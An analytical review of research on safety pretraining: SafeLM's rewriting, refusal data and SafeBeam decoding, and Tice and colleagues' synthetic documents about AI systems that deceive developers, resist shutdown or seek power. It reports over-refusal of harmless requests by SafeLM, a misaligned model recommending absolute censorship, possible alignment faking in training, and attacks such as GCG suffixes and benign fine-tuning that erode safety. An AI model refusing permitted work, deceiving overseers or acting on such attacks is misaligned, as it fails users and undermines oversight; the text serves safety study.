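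SafeLM and the standard model both follow the recipe of SmolLM2, an open family of small models. The two models share an architecture, training settings and a source corpus of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The main difference is how the researchers handled the harmful text, so the comparison is fairly clean.

### Turning harmful web text into safety data

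Maini and colleagues first had to find the harmful text. GPT-4o-mini read a sample of web pages and scored each from 0 (safe) to 5, with a brief reason. For the full corpus, they used two cheaper scorers: a small text classifier trained on scored examples, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model given the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. They assigned each page the higher of the two scores.

Taking the higher of the two scores catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. LLaMA 3.1-8B, which they tried but didn't choose, gave a harm score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because the writer had joked that the sun is a glowing ball that sends radiation at you. The pair they chose did better but still tended to score harmless pages too high.

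Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were. LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, using twelve different prompts, and produced about 100 billion tokens in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. The researchers prompted it to explain why the material was sensitive and to make each sentence safe to read on its own. One source page was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was. The rewriting was meant to keep the knowledge and change its setting, but some detail can be lost. The printed part of this conversation leaves out both Duluth and 1920.

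The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, gives a reason and, where appropriate, offers an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations to add variety. They then used LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct to turn these conversations into articles like those on educational websites. They call these articles moral education data.

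### Harm-warning tokens and SafeBeam

The harm-warning token marks unsafe text but leaves it in the corpus. Maini and colleagues inserted the token at random at about 5% of the positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. A model trained on this text learns to assign the token a higher probability when the surrounding content is harmful, so that probability works as a running estimate of harm.

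SafeBeam uses that estimate during generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the most likely results. Before that last step, SafeBeam computes the probability that the warning token would come next after each extended answer, and discards the half of the candidates where that probability is highest. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and the model gives the warning token a probability of 4% after "Dear customer, your account" and 0.1% after "I can't help with". SafeBeam will probably discard the first continuation, even if it has a higher probability under the model.

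SafeBeam takes much more compute than ordinary sampling, which runs the model once per token. To discard half the candidates and still have ten beams left, SafeBeam needs at least twenty candidates at each step, and it runs the model once for each.

### Attack success rates at three stages

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, except that models that had learned the warning token also received a few tagged examples. The post-training data combined a large set of ordinary conversations with two safety datasets, and refusals made up about 10% of the mixture. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) after each stage, using text-completion prompts for the base models and four collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench and AdvBench, for the later stages.

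| ASR after each stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Instruction and safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

In the abstract of the conference version, Maini and colleagues report a reduction in ASR from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in their chart). The lower figure was measured with SafeBeam, so the two differ in decoding as well as in pretraining. The same is true of the base models they compare, where the standard one has an ASR of 44% and the safety-pretrained one 11%. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model has an ASR of 28.8% as a base model and 23.0% after the mathematics fine-tuning. Of the 30.5-point gap after fine-tuning, 15.8 points come from safety pretraining with ordinary decoding, and the other 14.7 appear only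 with SafeBeam.

Those 14.7 points may not all be due to the warning token either. SafeBeam replaces random sampling with beam search, which tends to produce different text even without a filter. An ordinary beam search on the same model would separate the two effects, but the three conditions in the chart don't include one.

SafeBeam also works only if the person running the model chooses to use it, and anyone who downloads a model can decode however they like. For those users, the relevant comparison is 38.8% against 23.0%. The released model's full name lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but no warning token, so it may not support SafeBeam.

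Safety tuning almost closed the wide gap between the base models, leaving a difference of at most 1.6 points between any two. A wide gap opened again only after the mathematics fine-tuning. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers and never lets customers fine-tune it would therefore have gained almost nothing on these tests. Harder tests might separate the models earlier, since ordinary safety tuning was enough to handle these requests. But as measured, the benefit to a finished model is almost entirely a reduction in one part of the total alignment tax, the repair that a model needs after later fine-tuning.

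### Lower starting point or slower erosion

Maini and colleagues write that their models show "only a marginal increase in ASR after benign finetuning", but with ordinary decoding the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. A commenter objected to the paper's wording in reply to *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum post that had welcomed the study as support for aligning models during pretraining. The commenter divided each model's ASR after the mathematics fine-tuning by its ASR as a base model. The result was 88% for the standard model, 80% for the safety-pretrained model, and 72% for the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam. By this measure, all three models lost most of what safety tuning had taught them, and the safety-pretrained ones ended with lower ASRs mainly because they had started lower.

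The comparison can be made exact. Let $B$ be a model's ASR as a base model and $r$ the fraction of it that returns after benign fine-tuning, so that the final ASR is $rB$. With "sp" for the safety-pretrained model, the gap splits into two parts:

$$r_{\text{std}}B_{\text{std}}-r_{\text{sp}}B_{\text{sp}}=\underbrace{r_{\text{std}}\,(B_{\text{std}}-B_{\text{sp}})}_{\text{lower starting point}}+\underbrace{(r_{\text{std}}-r_{\text{sp}})\,B_{\text{sp}}}_{\text{slower erosion}}$$

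With ordinary decoding, the lower starting point accounts for 13.5 points of the 15.8-point gain (85%), and slower erosion accounts for the other 2.3. With SafeBeam, the lower starting point accounts for 28.6 of 30.5 points (94%), and slower erosion for the other 1.9.

The recalculation uses different ASR tests for base models and finished assistants, so the 88% figure is not a true share. The split would still hold if switching tests changed every model's rate by the same factor, but nobody has checked this.

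Another participant in the discussion replied that the safety-pretrained models still had the lowest ASR at every stage. That is true, and for a company worried about harmful answers from a fine-tuned model, the final ASR matters more than how much it rose during fine-tuning. A lower starting ASR may even be better than slower erosion. If benign fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its base behaviour, as Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity would predict, a safer base model limits how unsafe it can become. If safety only eroded more slowly, a customer who fine-tuned for longer could still lose the whole advantage. One round of fine-tuning on one dataset can't show whether the limit holds.

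Neither explanation, however, shows that repair would take less training. Models that comply with 23% and 39% of harmful requests both need another round of safety training. The study doesn't include that second round, so it can't show whether the model at 23% would need fewer examples or less compute to get back to near zero. In the original safety tuning, the same number of examples lowered compliance from 44.1% to 1.6% in the standard model and from 28.8% to 0.7% in the other. A lower starting point therefore doesn't necessarily make the repair shorter.

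The gain from safety pretraining is clearer when nobody repeats the model's safety training after fine-tuning. Many people who fine-tune an open model on their own data won't think to do so. On these tests, the standard model would then answer about two in five harmful requests, and the safety-pretrained model fewer than one in four. Safety pretraining therefore makes the model safer for the same later effort, though it doesn't lower the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety.

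### Which data made the difference

Maini and colleagues also trained models with the ingredients added one at a time and measured each model's ASR after the mathematics fine-tuning. The ASRs of the first and last models match the ordinary-decoding figures above, so these measurements evidently did not use SafeBeam.

| Pretraining data | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
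| Raw web data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal conversations | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral education | 23.0% (20.0% in the text) | 42.9% |

Simply removing everything the scorers flagged made the model less safe than leaving it in. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is plausible and would be an argument against using filtering as a cheaper substitute for rewriting. But the difference is only five points, and they report no repeated training runs that would show how much the rate varies by chance.

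The last figure is 20.0% in the text but 23.0% in both the chart of this series and the chart of the three stages, so 23.0% is more likely to be right. Moral education lowered the ASR by 2.1 points, or by 5.1 if the text's figure is right. Adding the rewritten pages lowered it by 10.2 points and adding the refusal conversations by 8.5, so neither figure supports the claim that moral education "brings the largest gain".

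The order of the additions matters, though, because the researchers made the moral education articles out of the refusal conversations. Much of the articles' content was already in the training data when they were added, so adding them first might have shown a larger effect. The series suggests that a developer who wants most of the benefit at the least expense could start with rewriting and refusals, but it doesn't show how well either would work alone.

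### Capability against the raw-data model

Maini and colleagues claim "no performance degradation on general tasks". The average over nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the model trained on raw data and 42.9% for the model trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education, but the individual benchmark scores support the claim less well.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Raw data | Safety-pretrained | Change |
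|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25% | 76.0% | 76.4% | +0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | about 25% | 45.1% | 45.8% | +0.7 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 50% | 77.2% | 76.3% | −0.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50% | 57.5% | 60.6% | +3.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25% | 41.0% | 40.2% | −0.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | about 0% | 35.2% | 33.3% | −1.9 |
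| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 27.4% | 28.8% | +1.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 18.8% | 20.0% | +1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 0% | 7.0% | 4.7% | −2.3 |

The average depends heavily on WinoGrande. Without it, the safety-pretrained model would be 0.3 points behind. Several of the other scores are so close to guessing that they could hardly have fallen. If a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate $c$, its score is

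$$s=c+(1-c)\,k .$$

For the raw-data model on MMLU, $c$ is 25% and $s$ is 27.4%, so $k$ is about 3%. Even if safety pretraining had removed all the knowledge that MMLU can detect, the score would have dropped by only 2.4 points. On CommonsenseQA the raw-data model did slightly worse than guessing, so the test couldn't show a loss. On GSM8K it could lose at most seven points. The largest possible losses on all three benchmarks would have lowered the nine-test average by only about one point.

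When scores are this low, a two-point change can therefore be a large change in ability. On GSM8K, the safety-pretrained model scored 4.7% instead of 7.0%, which means it solved a third fewer problems, roughly 62 instead of 92 out of 1,319. Chance in the selection of questions would seldom produce a gap that wide by itself, but differences between training runs might, and the scores of the intermediate models (5.7% with only safe pages, 7.7% with rewriting) vary enough to suggest that they do. If the loss is real, it appeared when the refusals and moral education were added, since the model with rewritten pages had the best score of the four.

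The loss on TriviaQA looks a little more systematic, since all three models with altered data scored below the raw-data model, at 34.6%, 33.0% and 33.3%. One would expect some loss of factual recall if filtering and rewriting strip names and dates from web pages, as in the Duluth example. Nobody knows whether either loss would carry over to a model that solves most school mathematics problems. The table rules out a large loss on the easier tests, ARC-Easy and PIQA, where a model of this size scores well above chance and the changes were under one point.

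The table also omits the model trained with warning tokens, so it doesn't show the capability of the version with the lowest ASR, 8.3%. Multiple-choice tests wouldn't reveal how SafeBeam affects longer writing. The nine benchmarks also leave out instruction following. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a substantial drop there for SafeLM because it refuses so many harmless requests, although Maini and colleagues' own test found no rise in needless refusals.

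### When to introduce the safety data

Most of the same researchers then asked whether safety data has to be present from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained further 1.7-billion-parameter models for 600 billion tokens each and varied only when the safety data was introduced. One run used it from the beginning (0%). Two others trained first on safe pages alone and added the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tokens after 20% or 60% of the tokens. The run labelled 100% never received them, so it is the same as the safe-pages-only model. They tested the models after the same three stages and also attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

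Ordinary decoding used top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The best starting point depended on how the model decoded.

| Test | Best start, top-k sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

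Sam and colleagues conclude that starting earlier is generally better. That holds for SafeBeam on the first three tests, but with ordinary sampling a delayed start did at least as well. They suggest that a model may gain from absorbing general text before it sees safety material, much as children learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies entirely on the link between harmful content and the warning token, and a model that sees the token from the start has more examples to learn that link from.

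Their measurements of the models' internal states suggest the same thing. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe web text using only the final layer's activations, and it did best on models that had seen the warning tokens from the start. The classifier scored around 0.8 on all the models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the differences between models were only a few hundredths.

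The experiment varies timing and quantity together. A model that starts on the safety mixture at 0% of pretraining trains on 600 billion tokens of it, one that starts at 20% trains on 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% trains on 240 billion. An early start could therefore work best with SafeBeam because it provides more tagged text. With ordinary sampling, quantity alone can't explain the results if more safety data is always better, because the model with the most wasn't the safest. Perhaps a delay does help, or perhaps 600 billion tokens of the mixture is more than the ideal amount. To separate timing from quantity, one could place a fixed amount of the mixture, say 240 billion tokens, at the beginning, middle or end of training.

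Such an experiment would also show whether a model keeps what it learned from early safety data through hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, which a developer would need to know before trying to save money by stopping the safety data early. Sam and colleagues didn't test this, because they varied when the safety data began but always continued it until pretraining ended.

The choice of comparison also favors the safety data. In the earlier ablation, the model trained only on safe pages had a higher ASR than the one trained on raw data, 43.8% against 38.8%. The timing study uses the safe-pages-only model as its untreated baseline and has no raw-data model in its capability table. Gains over that baseline may be several points larger than gains over a model trained on raw data. The error bands don't account for this difference, because they reflect only repeated sampling of answers.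 SafeBeam involves no randomness and has no bands, which shows that the seeds changed the generated answers and not the pretraining.

Averaged over seven of Maini and colleagues' nine benchmarks, capability scores were 37.2% for the 0% start, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for the safe-pages-only model. Starting early did not reduce capability relative to starting late. It also did not increase needless refusals with ordinary sampling, though it increased them slightly with SafeBeam. The capability scores otherwise follow no clear trend, since the 60% start scored lower than both the 20% start and the safe-pages-only model.

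The first study's raw-data score can't reliably fill in for the one missing from the second, because the two studies' scores don't match. On the same seven benchmarks, the first study's safety-pretrained model averaged 40.1%, about three points above the second study's 0% start, even though Sam and colleagues describe that start as mirroring the earlier setup. Different test settings may explain the gap. Comparisons within each study are safer. In both, models trained with safety data from the beginning scored higher than models trained on safe pages alone, by 0.1 points in the first study and 1.1 points in the second. The one-point difference between those two results is as large as any loss of capability these averages could be expected to reveal at 1.7 billion parameters. In the first study, which has the only raw-data control, the safety-pretrained model was 0.1 points behind the control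 on those seven benchmarks and 0.1 points ahead on all nine.

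## Experiments that add examples of well-behaved AI systems to pretraining

SafeLM's refusal dialogues don't deal with situations in which an AI system has the chance to deceive its developers, resist shutdown or gain power that nobody meant it to have. Tice and colleagues built their pretraining data around such situations, in a study they released in January 2026 and revised in February.

The researchers start from the idea that a language model learns how AI systems behave from its pretraining text. That text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may act like the AI systems it has read about. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and they tested whether text about well-behaved AI systems would have the opposite effect.

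### Four models and two sets of questions

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the standard model on ordinary web text and midtraining data. For the filtered model, they used a keyword list to remove nearly everything about AI, roughly 9% of the text, and replaced it with repeated samples of the rest. They trained the other two models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One model's synthetic documents were about AI systems that behave badly, and the other's were about AI systems that behave well.

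The documents closely match the test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the two-choice questions from AI safety articles, essays and podcasts. For each of these questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and takes the aligned action, with its reasons for avoiding the alternative, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned action. Claude wrote the other 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers generated no documents for these. The textbook questions test whether the effect carries over to situations the documents don't cover. But these questions are still fairly close to the documents, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar risks.

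How closely the documents match the test scenarios seems to matter a great deal. In a side experiment on filtered text, Tice and colleagues tried two kinds of fiction during midtraining. One was public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and the other was stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both did much worse than the documents that matched the test scenarios. They point out that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, but accept that the matching documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the difference.

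### Misalignment before and after post-training

The table gives the misalignment rates. The two right-hand columns show the rates after post-training, for the questions with matching documents. In the last column, the system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before a conversation) describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Model | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
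|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Good examples | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

In the base models, adding good examples cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Filtering alone cut it less, to 31% and 22%. Doing both cut it to 4% on both sets. After post-training, however, doing both was no better than adding good examples alone (15.6% against 13.2% without a system prompt), so a developer who adds the examples can probably save the cost of filtering.

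Random answers would score 50%, so the standard model's 45% suggests a lack of preference more than a tendency to misbehave. Tice and colleagues also found that the standard model had the strongest bias towards options in a particular position in the list. Because they averaged over both orders, this bias pulls the score towards 50%. The good examples may mainly have taught a small model to recognise which of two actions a well-behaved AI would take. A more capable model may already be able to do this. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when the researchers asked it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when they asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would.

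Identical post-training narrowed but didn't close the gap between the standard model and the model pretrained with good examples. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

The model with bad examples was the most misaligned of the four base models, yet after post-training it was safer than the standard model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early may be easier to correct, as other researchers found with toxic text. But two more models, which were given the bad examples only near the end of base-model training, finished at 42% and 43% with the same prompt. The effect is too uncertain to rely on, because it changes direction with timing and rests on one run of each model.

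### What the mismatch means for the tax

Without a system prompt, the rate for the model with good examples rose from 9.2% before post-training to 13.2% after it. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in subject matter. Their pretraining documents were about deception and power-seeking, while the post-training safety data came from three public datasets mostly about misuse.

The mismatch explains why post-training failed to improve the model, but not why the model got worse, since training on another subject should leave its behaviour roughly unchanged. Some of the rise may be an artefact of the test, because a base model completes a text while a post-trained model answers a chat message. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the post-trained model's rate was 9.3%, almost the same as the base model's. Forgetting may also account for some of the rise, because post-training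 used about 4 billion tokens of conversation that had little to do with how an AI should treat its developers.

For the total alignment tax, the mismatch matters more than the small rise. Suppose a post-training mix contains $d$ examples about misuse and $e$ examples about deception and power-seeking, and let $M(b,d,e)$ be the misalignment rate of the finished model that started from base $b$. The experiment held $d$ at its usual value $d_0$ and kept $e$ near zero:

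$$M(\text{std},d_0,0)=33.5\%,\qquad M(\text{good},d_0,0)=9.3\%.$$

The effort that the documents save is the smallest $e$ for which $M(\text{std},d_0,e)$ also falls to 9.3%. The experiment never varied $e$, so this could be 1,000 examples or 100,000. It does show that $d$ has little influence on this measure. With the system prompt worded most like the base-model test, the standard model's rate was 45% before post-training and 41% after.

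The developer therefore still needs all of the misuse examples, because they teach the model to handle harmful requests and the researchers didn't measure whether the documents lower the attack success rate. Early training saves later effort only where both stages target the same behaviour. A company that already fine-tunes against deception and power-seeking could perhaps do less of that fine-tuning, while one that fine-tunes only against misuse gets a model that is safer in a new respect, at some extra expense.

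In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) designed the two stages to work together. Just before alignment fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents about its specification, which is the developer's written account of how it should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. Documents of this kind might make each later example more effective, which would save effort.

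### Whether the capability loss is minimal

After post-training, Tice and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks and found an average drop in capability of at most four percentage points, which they call a "minimal safety tax." PopQA tests recall of facts, and CUTE tests knowledge of how words are spelled. The last two columns are for models trained on the examples of well-behaved AI late, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it.

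| Benchmark | Standard | Good examples throughout | Only in midtraining | Only after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC-Easy | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE | 33% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

The rounded scores average 49.3% for the standard model and 44.7% for the model trained with good examples throughout, a loss of about 4.6 points. That is slightly more than the standard model's lead over Llama 2 7B, which averaged 45.3%. ARC-Easy and PIQA account for over two thirds of the loss. With the same correction for guessing used for SafeLM's benchmarks, the share of PIQA questions that the model could answer without guessing fell from 32% to 10%.

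With only one training run per model, the researchers couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance, but the other models in the study give a rough idea. One was trained on the same documents throughout, but with filtered text as the rest of its data. It matched the standard model on PIQA and nearly matched it on ARC-Easy, but scored only 24% on GSM8K, eleven points below the standard model. Two models trained on the same good examples had their largest losses on different tests, which suggests that a ten-point change on one benchmark may have little to do with alignment.

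The averages are more consistent. Of the eleven models tested, the three trained on synthetic documents throughout pretraining have the lowest averages, at 44.7%, 46.0% and 46.7%. Chance alone would seldom produce that ordering, so part of the loss is probably real. One of the three is the model given bad examples, which also scored poorly on PIQA (54%). The loss therefore seems to come from adding a large amount of synthetic text or changing the order of the training data, not from teaching good behaviour as such. Tice and colleagues mention the changed order as a possible cause.

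Their main explanation is that the makers of DCLM, the web corpus they used, had tuned its mixture to do well on benchmarks that include MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so almost any addition would move the mixture away from its best point. The scores fit this explanation. With good examples throughout, the average over those four benchmarks fell by about seven points, while the average over the other three fell by one, although scores on PopQA, one of the three, were so low to begin with that they could hardly fall. Commercial developers tune their mixtures too, so they would have to either tune again with the documents included or accept a weaker model.

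"Minimal" is more defensible for the models trained on the documents late, which lost about two points. Their MMLU scores still fell by six points, although the paper describes them as largely consistent. Every model also went through full post-training, so none of these figures measures the total alignment tax.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues tried two schedules that add synthetic documents late in training, neither of which needs a new pretraining run. In the first, they spread 500 million synthetic tokens through midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. In the second, they trained a finished standard base model on one billion more tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from the midtraining data. Both schedules used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as adding them throughout training.

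| When the model read the good examples | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, helpful-honest-harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Only in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Only after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Among base models, adding the documents later in training worked better, and the model trained on them last chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about compassion after its main pretraining, offers the plausible explanation that what a model learns last may be more salient in its memory.

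Post-training removed much of that advantage. The rate rose by 14 points for the model trained on the documents last and by 18 points for the model trained on them in midtraining, compared with four points for insertion throughout. A change of test format alone cannot explain rises this large, so post-training probably weakened the documents' effect. Insertion throughout seems to have had a more durable effect, perhaps because those models were trained on ten times as many documents.

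Even so, the model trained on the documents last scored 15.2%, two points worse than the 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. The gap is little larger than the standard errors, which are 0.7 and 1.5 points and reflect only variation in the wording of the questions. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, there was no gap. A tenth of the documents thus gave at least nine tenths of the benefit.

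Insertion during midtraining did less well. Tice and colleagues write that it captures the majority of the benefit, and with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt it captured about 80%. Without a system prompt it captured only half, and on the textbook questions about 40%. Neither the number of documents nor their recency explains this result, since both late models were trained on the same number and the midtraining model received them only slightly earlier. The same ordering appeared in the models with filtered text, where insertion during midtraining gave the highest misalignment rate after post-training (20.4%, against 11.9% for the short final stage). The repeated result makes chance a less likely explanation, but nobody has a good account of the cause.

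In midtraining, the misalignment rates usually reached their final level early, so the researchers think much less synthetic data may be enough.

### The missing control

When the researchers posted an early draft on a web forum for comment, one reader questioned whether it mattered when the models were trained on the synthetic documents. The models might have stayed aligned because of the documents' content, regardless of the timing. To test this, the reader proposed fine-tuning the ordinary pretrained model on the same number and kind of documents, then putting it through the same post-training and further fine-tuning. The reader gave even odds that this model would stay as aligned as the one trained on the documents during pretraining. The reader also suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions.

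The objection matters for the total tax because, if a short stage of fine-tuning on documents works as well as changing all of pretraining, a developer gains nothing from the more expensive option.

The researchers replied that they wanted to run such comparisons, and gave two reasons to expect that starting early is worthwhile. First, later fine-tuning often erodes capabilities, so developers may want to reserve the end of training for capabilities. Second, a model that enters post-training with good dispositions may be less likely to become misaligned and merely pretend to be aligned during training. If so, early documents could help even when two finished models have the same misalignment rate. This argument is reasonable, but the models in the study are too weak to test it.

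The revised study supplied most of the missing control by training a finished standard base model on the documents after midtraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes that kind of continued pretraining as mechanically equivalent to fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The model's result, 15.2% against 13.2%, largely supports the forum reader. Most of the benefit comes from the content of the documents, and a developer can get it without changing the main pretraining run. The control still isn't exact, because this model was trained on a tenth as many documents as the model with insertion throughout, and this happened before post-training, whereas a developer might prefer to add the documents afterwards.

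A comparison of the total alignment tax needs one more control, a standard model whose post-training includes chat examples about deception and power-seeking. Results from ordinary models hint at what this control would show. Tice and colleagues ran their test on Olmo 3 7B and its predecessor, neither of which had this kind of alignment pretraining. The study borrowed its fine-tuning mixture from the developers of Olmo 3 7B.

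| Post-trained model | No system prompt | Helpful-honest-harmless prompt | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 34.9% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Good examples throughout | 13.2% | 9.3% | 45% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 17.3% | 7.7% | 64% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15.2% | 13.3% | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.1% | 18.8% | 45% |

Both Olmo models are about as well aligned on this test as the model with good examples, and far more capable. They were trained on much more text and had more extensive post-training, so they can't be compared cleanly with the study's models. But their results show that models of this size can reach low rates with conventional training. The standard model's 34% is therefore a poor guide to the best that conventional training can do, and the documents might help much less on a stronger starting model.

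*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* allows a more direct comparison on a stronger model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. One set of training data consists of blog posts, emails and similar documents about a Gemini model with the desired traits. The other consists of chats in which the assistant shows those traits. Because both sets teach the same traits, a difference between the resulting models would reflect the format of the training data.

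### Further fine-tuning after release

Alignment pretraining could still lower the total cost of alignment if developers didn't have to realign models after later fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks. Whatever its pretraining data, each model stayed at about the misalignment rate it had after post-training.

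An effect reported in the early draft vanished when the researchers repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mixture, and they concluded that they had mostly been interpreting noise. In the original test, after about 120 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, the standard model had seemed to return to its old misalignment rate while the models with good examples became even more aligned, as Ji and colleagues' account of elasticity would predict.

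They take the revised result as a sign that alignment pretraining is robust. It is, but ordinary training was also robust on this measure, and a developer saves no repair work if neither model needs repair. SafeLM's standard counterpart, by contrast, lost most of its safety after further training on school mathematics. The difference probably comes from what was measured. Safety tuning had greatly changed how that model responded to harmful requests, so later training could undo a lot, whereas post-training had only slightly changed the choices this study's standard model made in these scenarios.

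No type of pretraining consistently protected against emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model to become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned on all three datasets. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained with good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

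The documents may be too narrow to prevent this. They had little effect on scores in general personality tests, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as manipulativeness. A model can learn that an AI should not deceive its developers and still learn to give reckless advice. O'Brien, one of the study's authors, has repeated the negative finding and described follow-up work on keeping a model's character robust when post-training accidentally rewards a misaligned one.

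That problem is most pressing in reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out of their post-training. Geodesic Research, the lab behind the study, now argues that long stretches of reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most important source of misalignment, and concedes that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through commercial post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports preliminary experiments on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers train the model between pretraining and reinforcement learning on documents like those Tice and colleagues wrote, to see whether the effect survives at that scale and in realistic agentic tasks.

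## Experiments that compare early training with later safety fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues didn't train a model that learned about deception and power-seeking only in post-training. Other researchers have run this kind of comparison for other behaviours, giving one model an intervention during pretraining and another the same intervention only afterwards. This is the most direct way to test whether early training reduces the need for later safety fine-tuning. But if the late model receives too little of the intervention, early training looks better than it is.

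### Preference scores from the start of pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran an early version of the comparison on very small models, with 124 million parameters (the size of the smallest GPT-2) and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. They wanted the models to avoid offensive text and personal information such as phone numbers, and to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Although the title refers to human preferences, a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a code-style checker scored the training text automatically.

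They tried several ways of using the scores, and conditional training worked best overall. They split each document into segments (sentences or lines of code), gave each segment $x^i$ a score $R(x^i)$, and put a marker $c^i$ in front of it, meaning "good" if the score reached a threshold $t$ and "bad" if it didn't. The model then learned to predict the marked text in the ordinary way, by maximising

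$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^n,x^n),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. To get good text from the finished model, the user starts it off with the "good" marker. The model can therefore learn grammar and facts from offensive pages without imitating them when it matters. Filtering, which discards the bad documents, was often nearly as good at preventing unwanted output but made the models noticeably less capable on two of the three tasks.

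Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models trained this way were slightly more accurate than ordinarily pretrained models on Lambada, a word-prediction test, but did worse on a test of writing working code.

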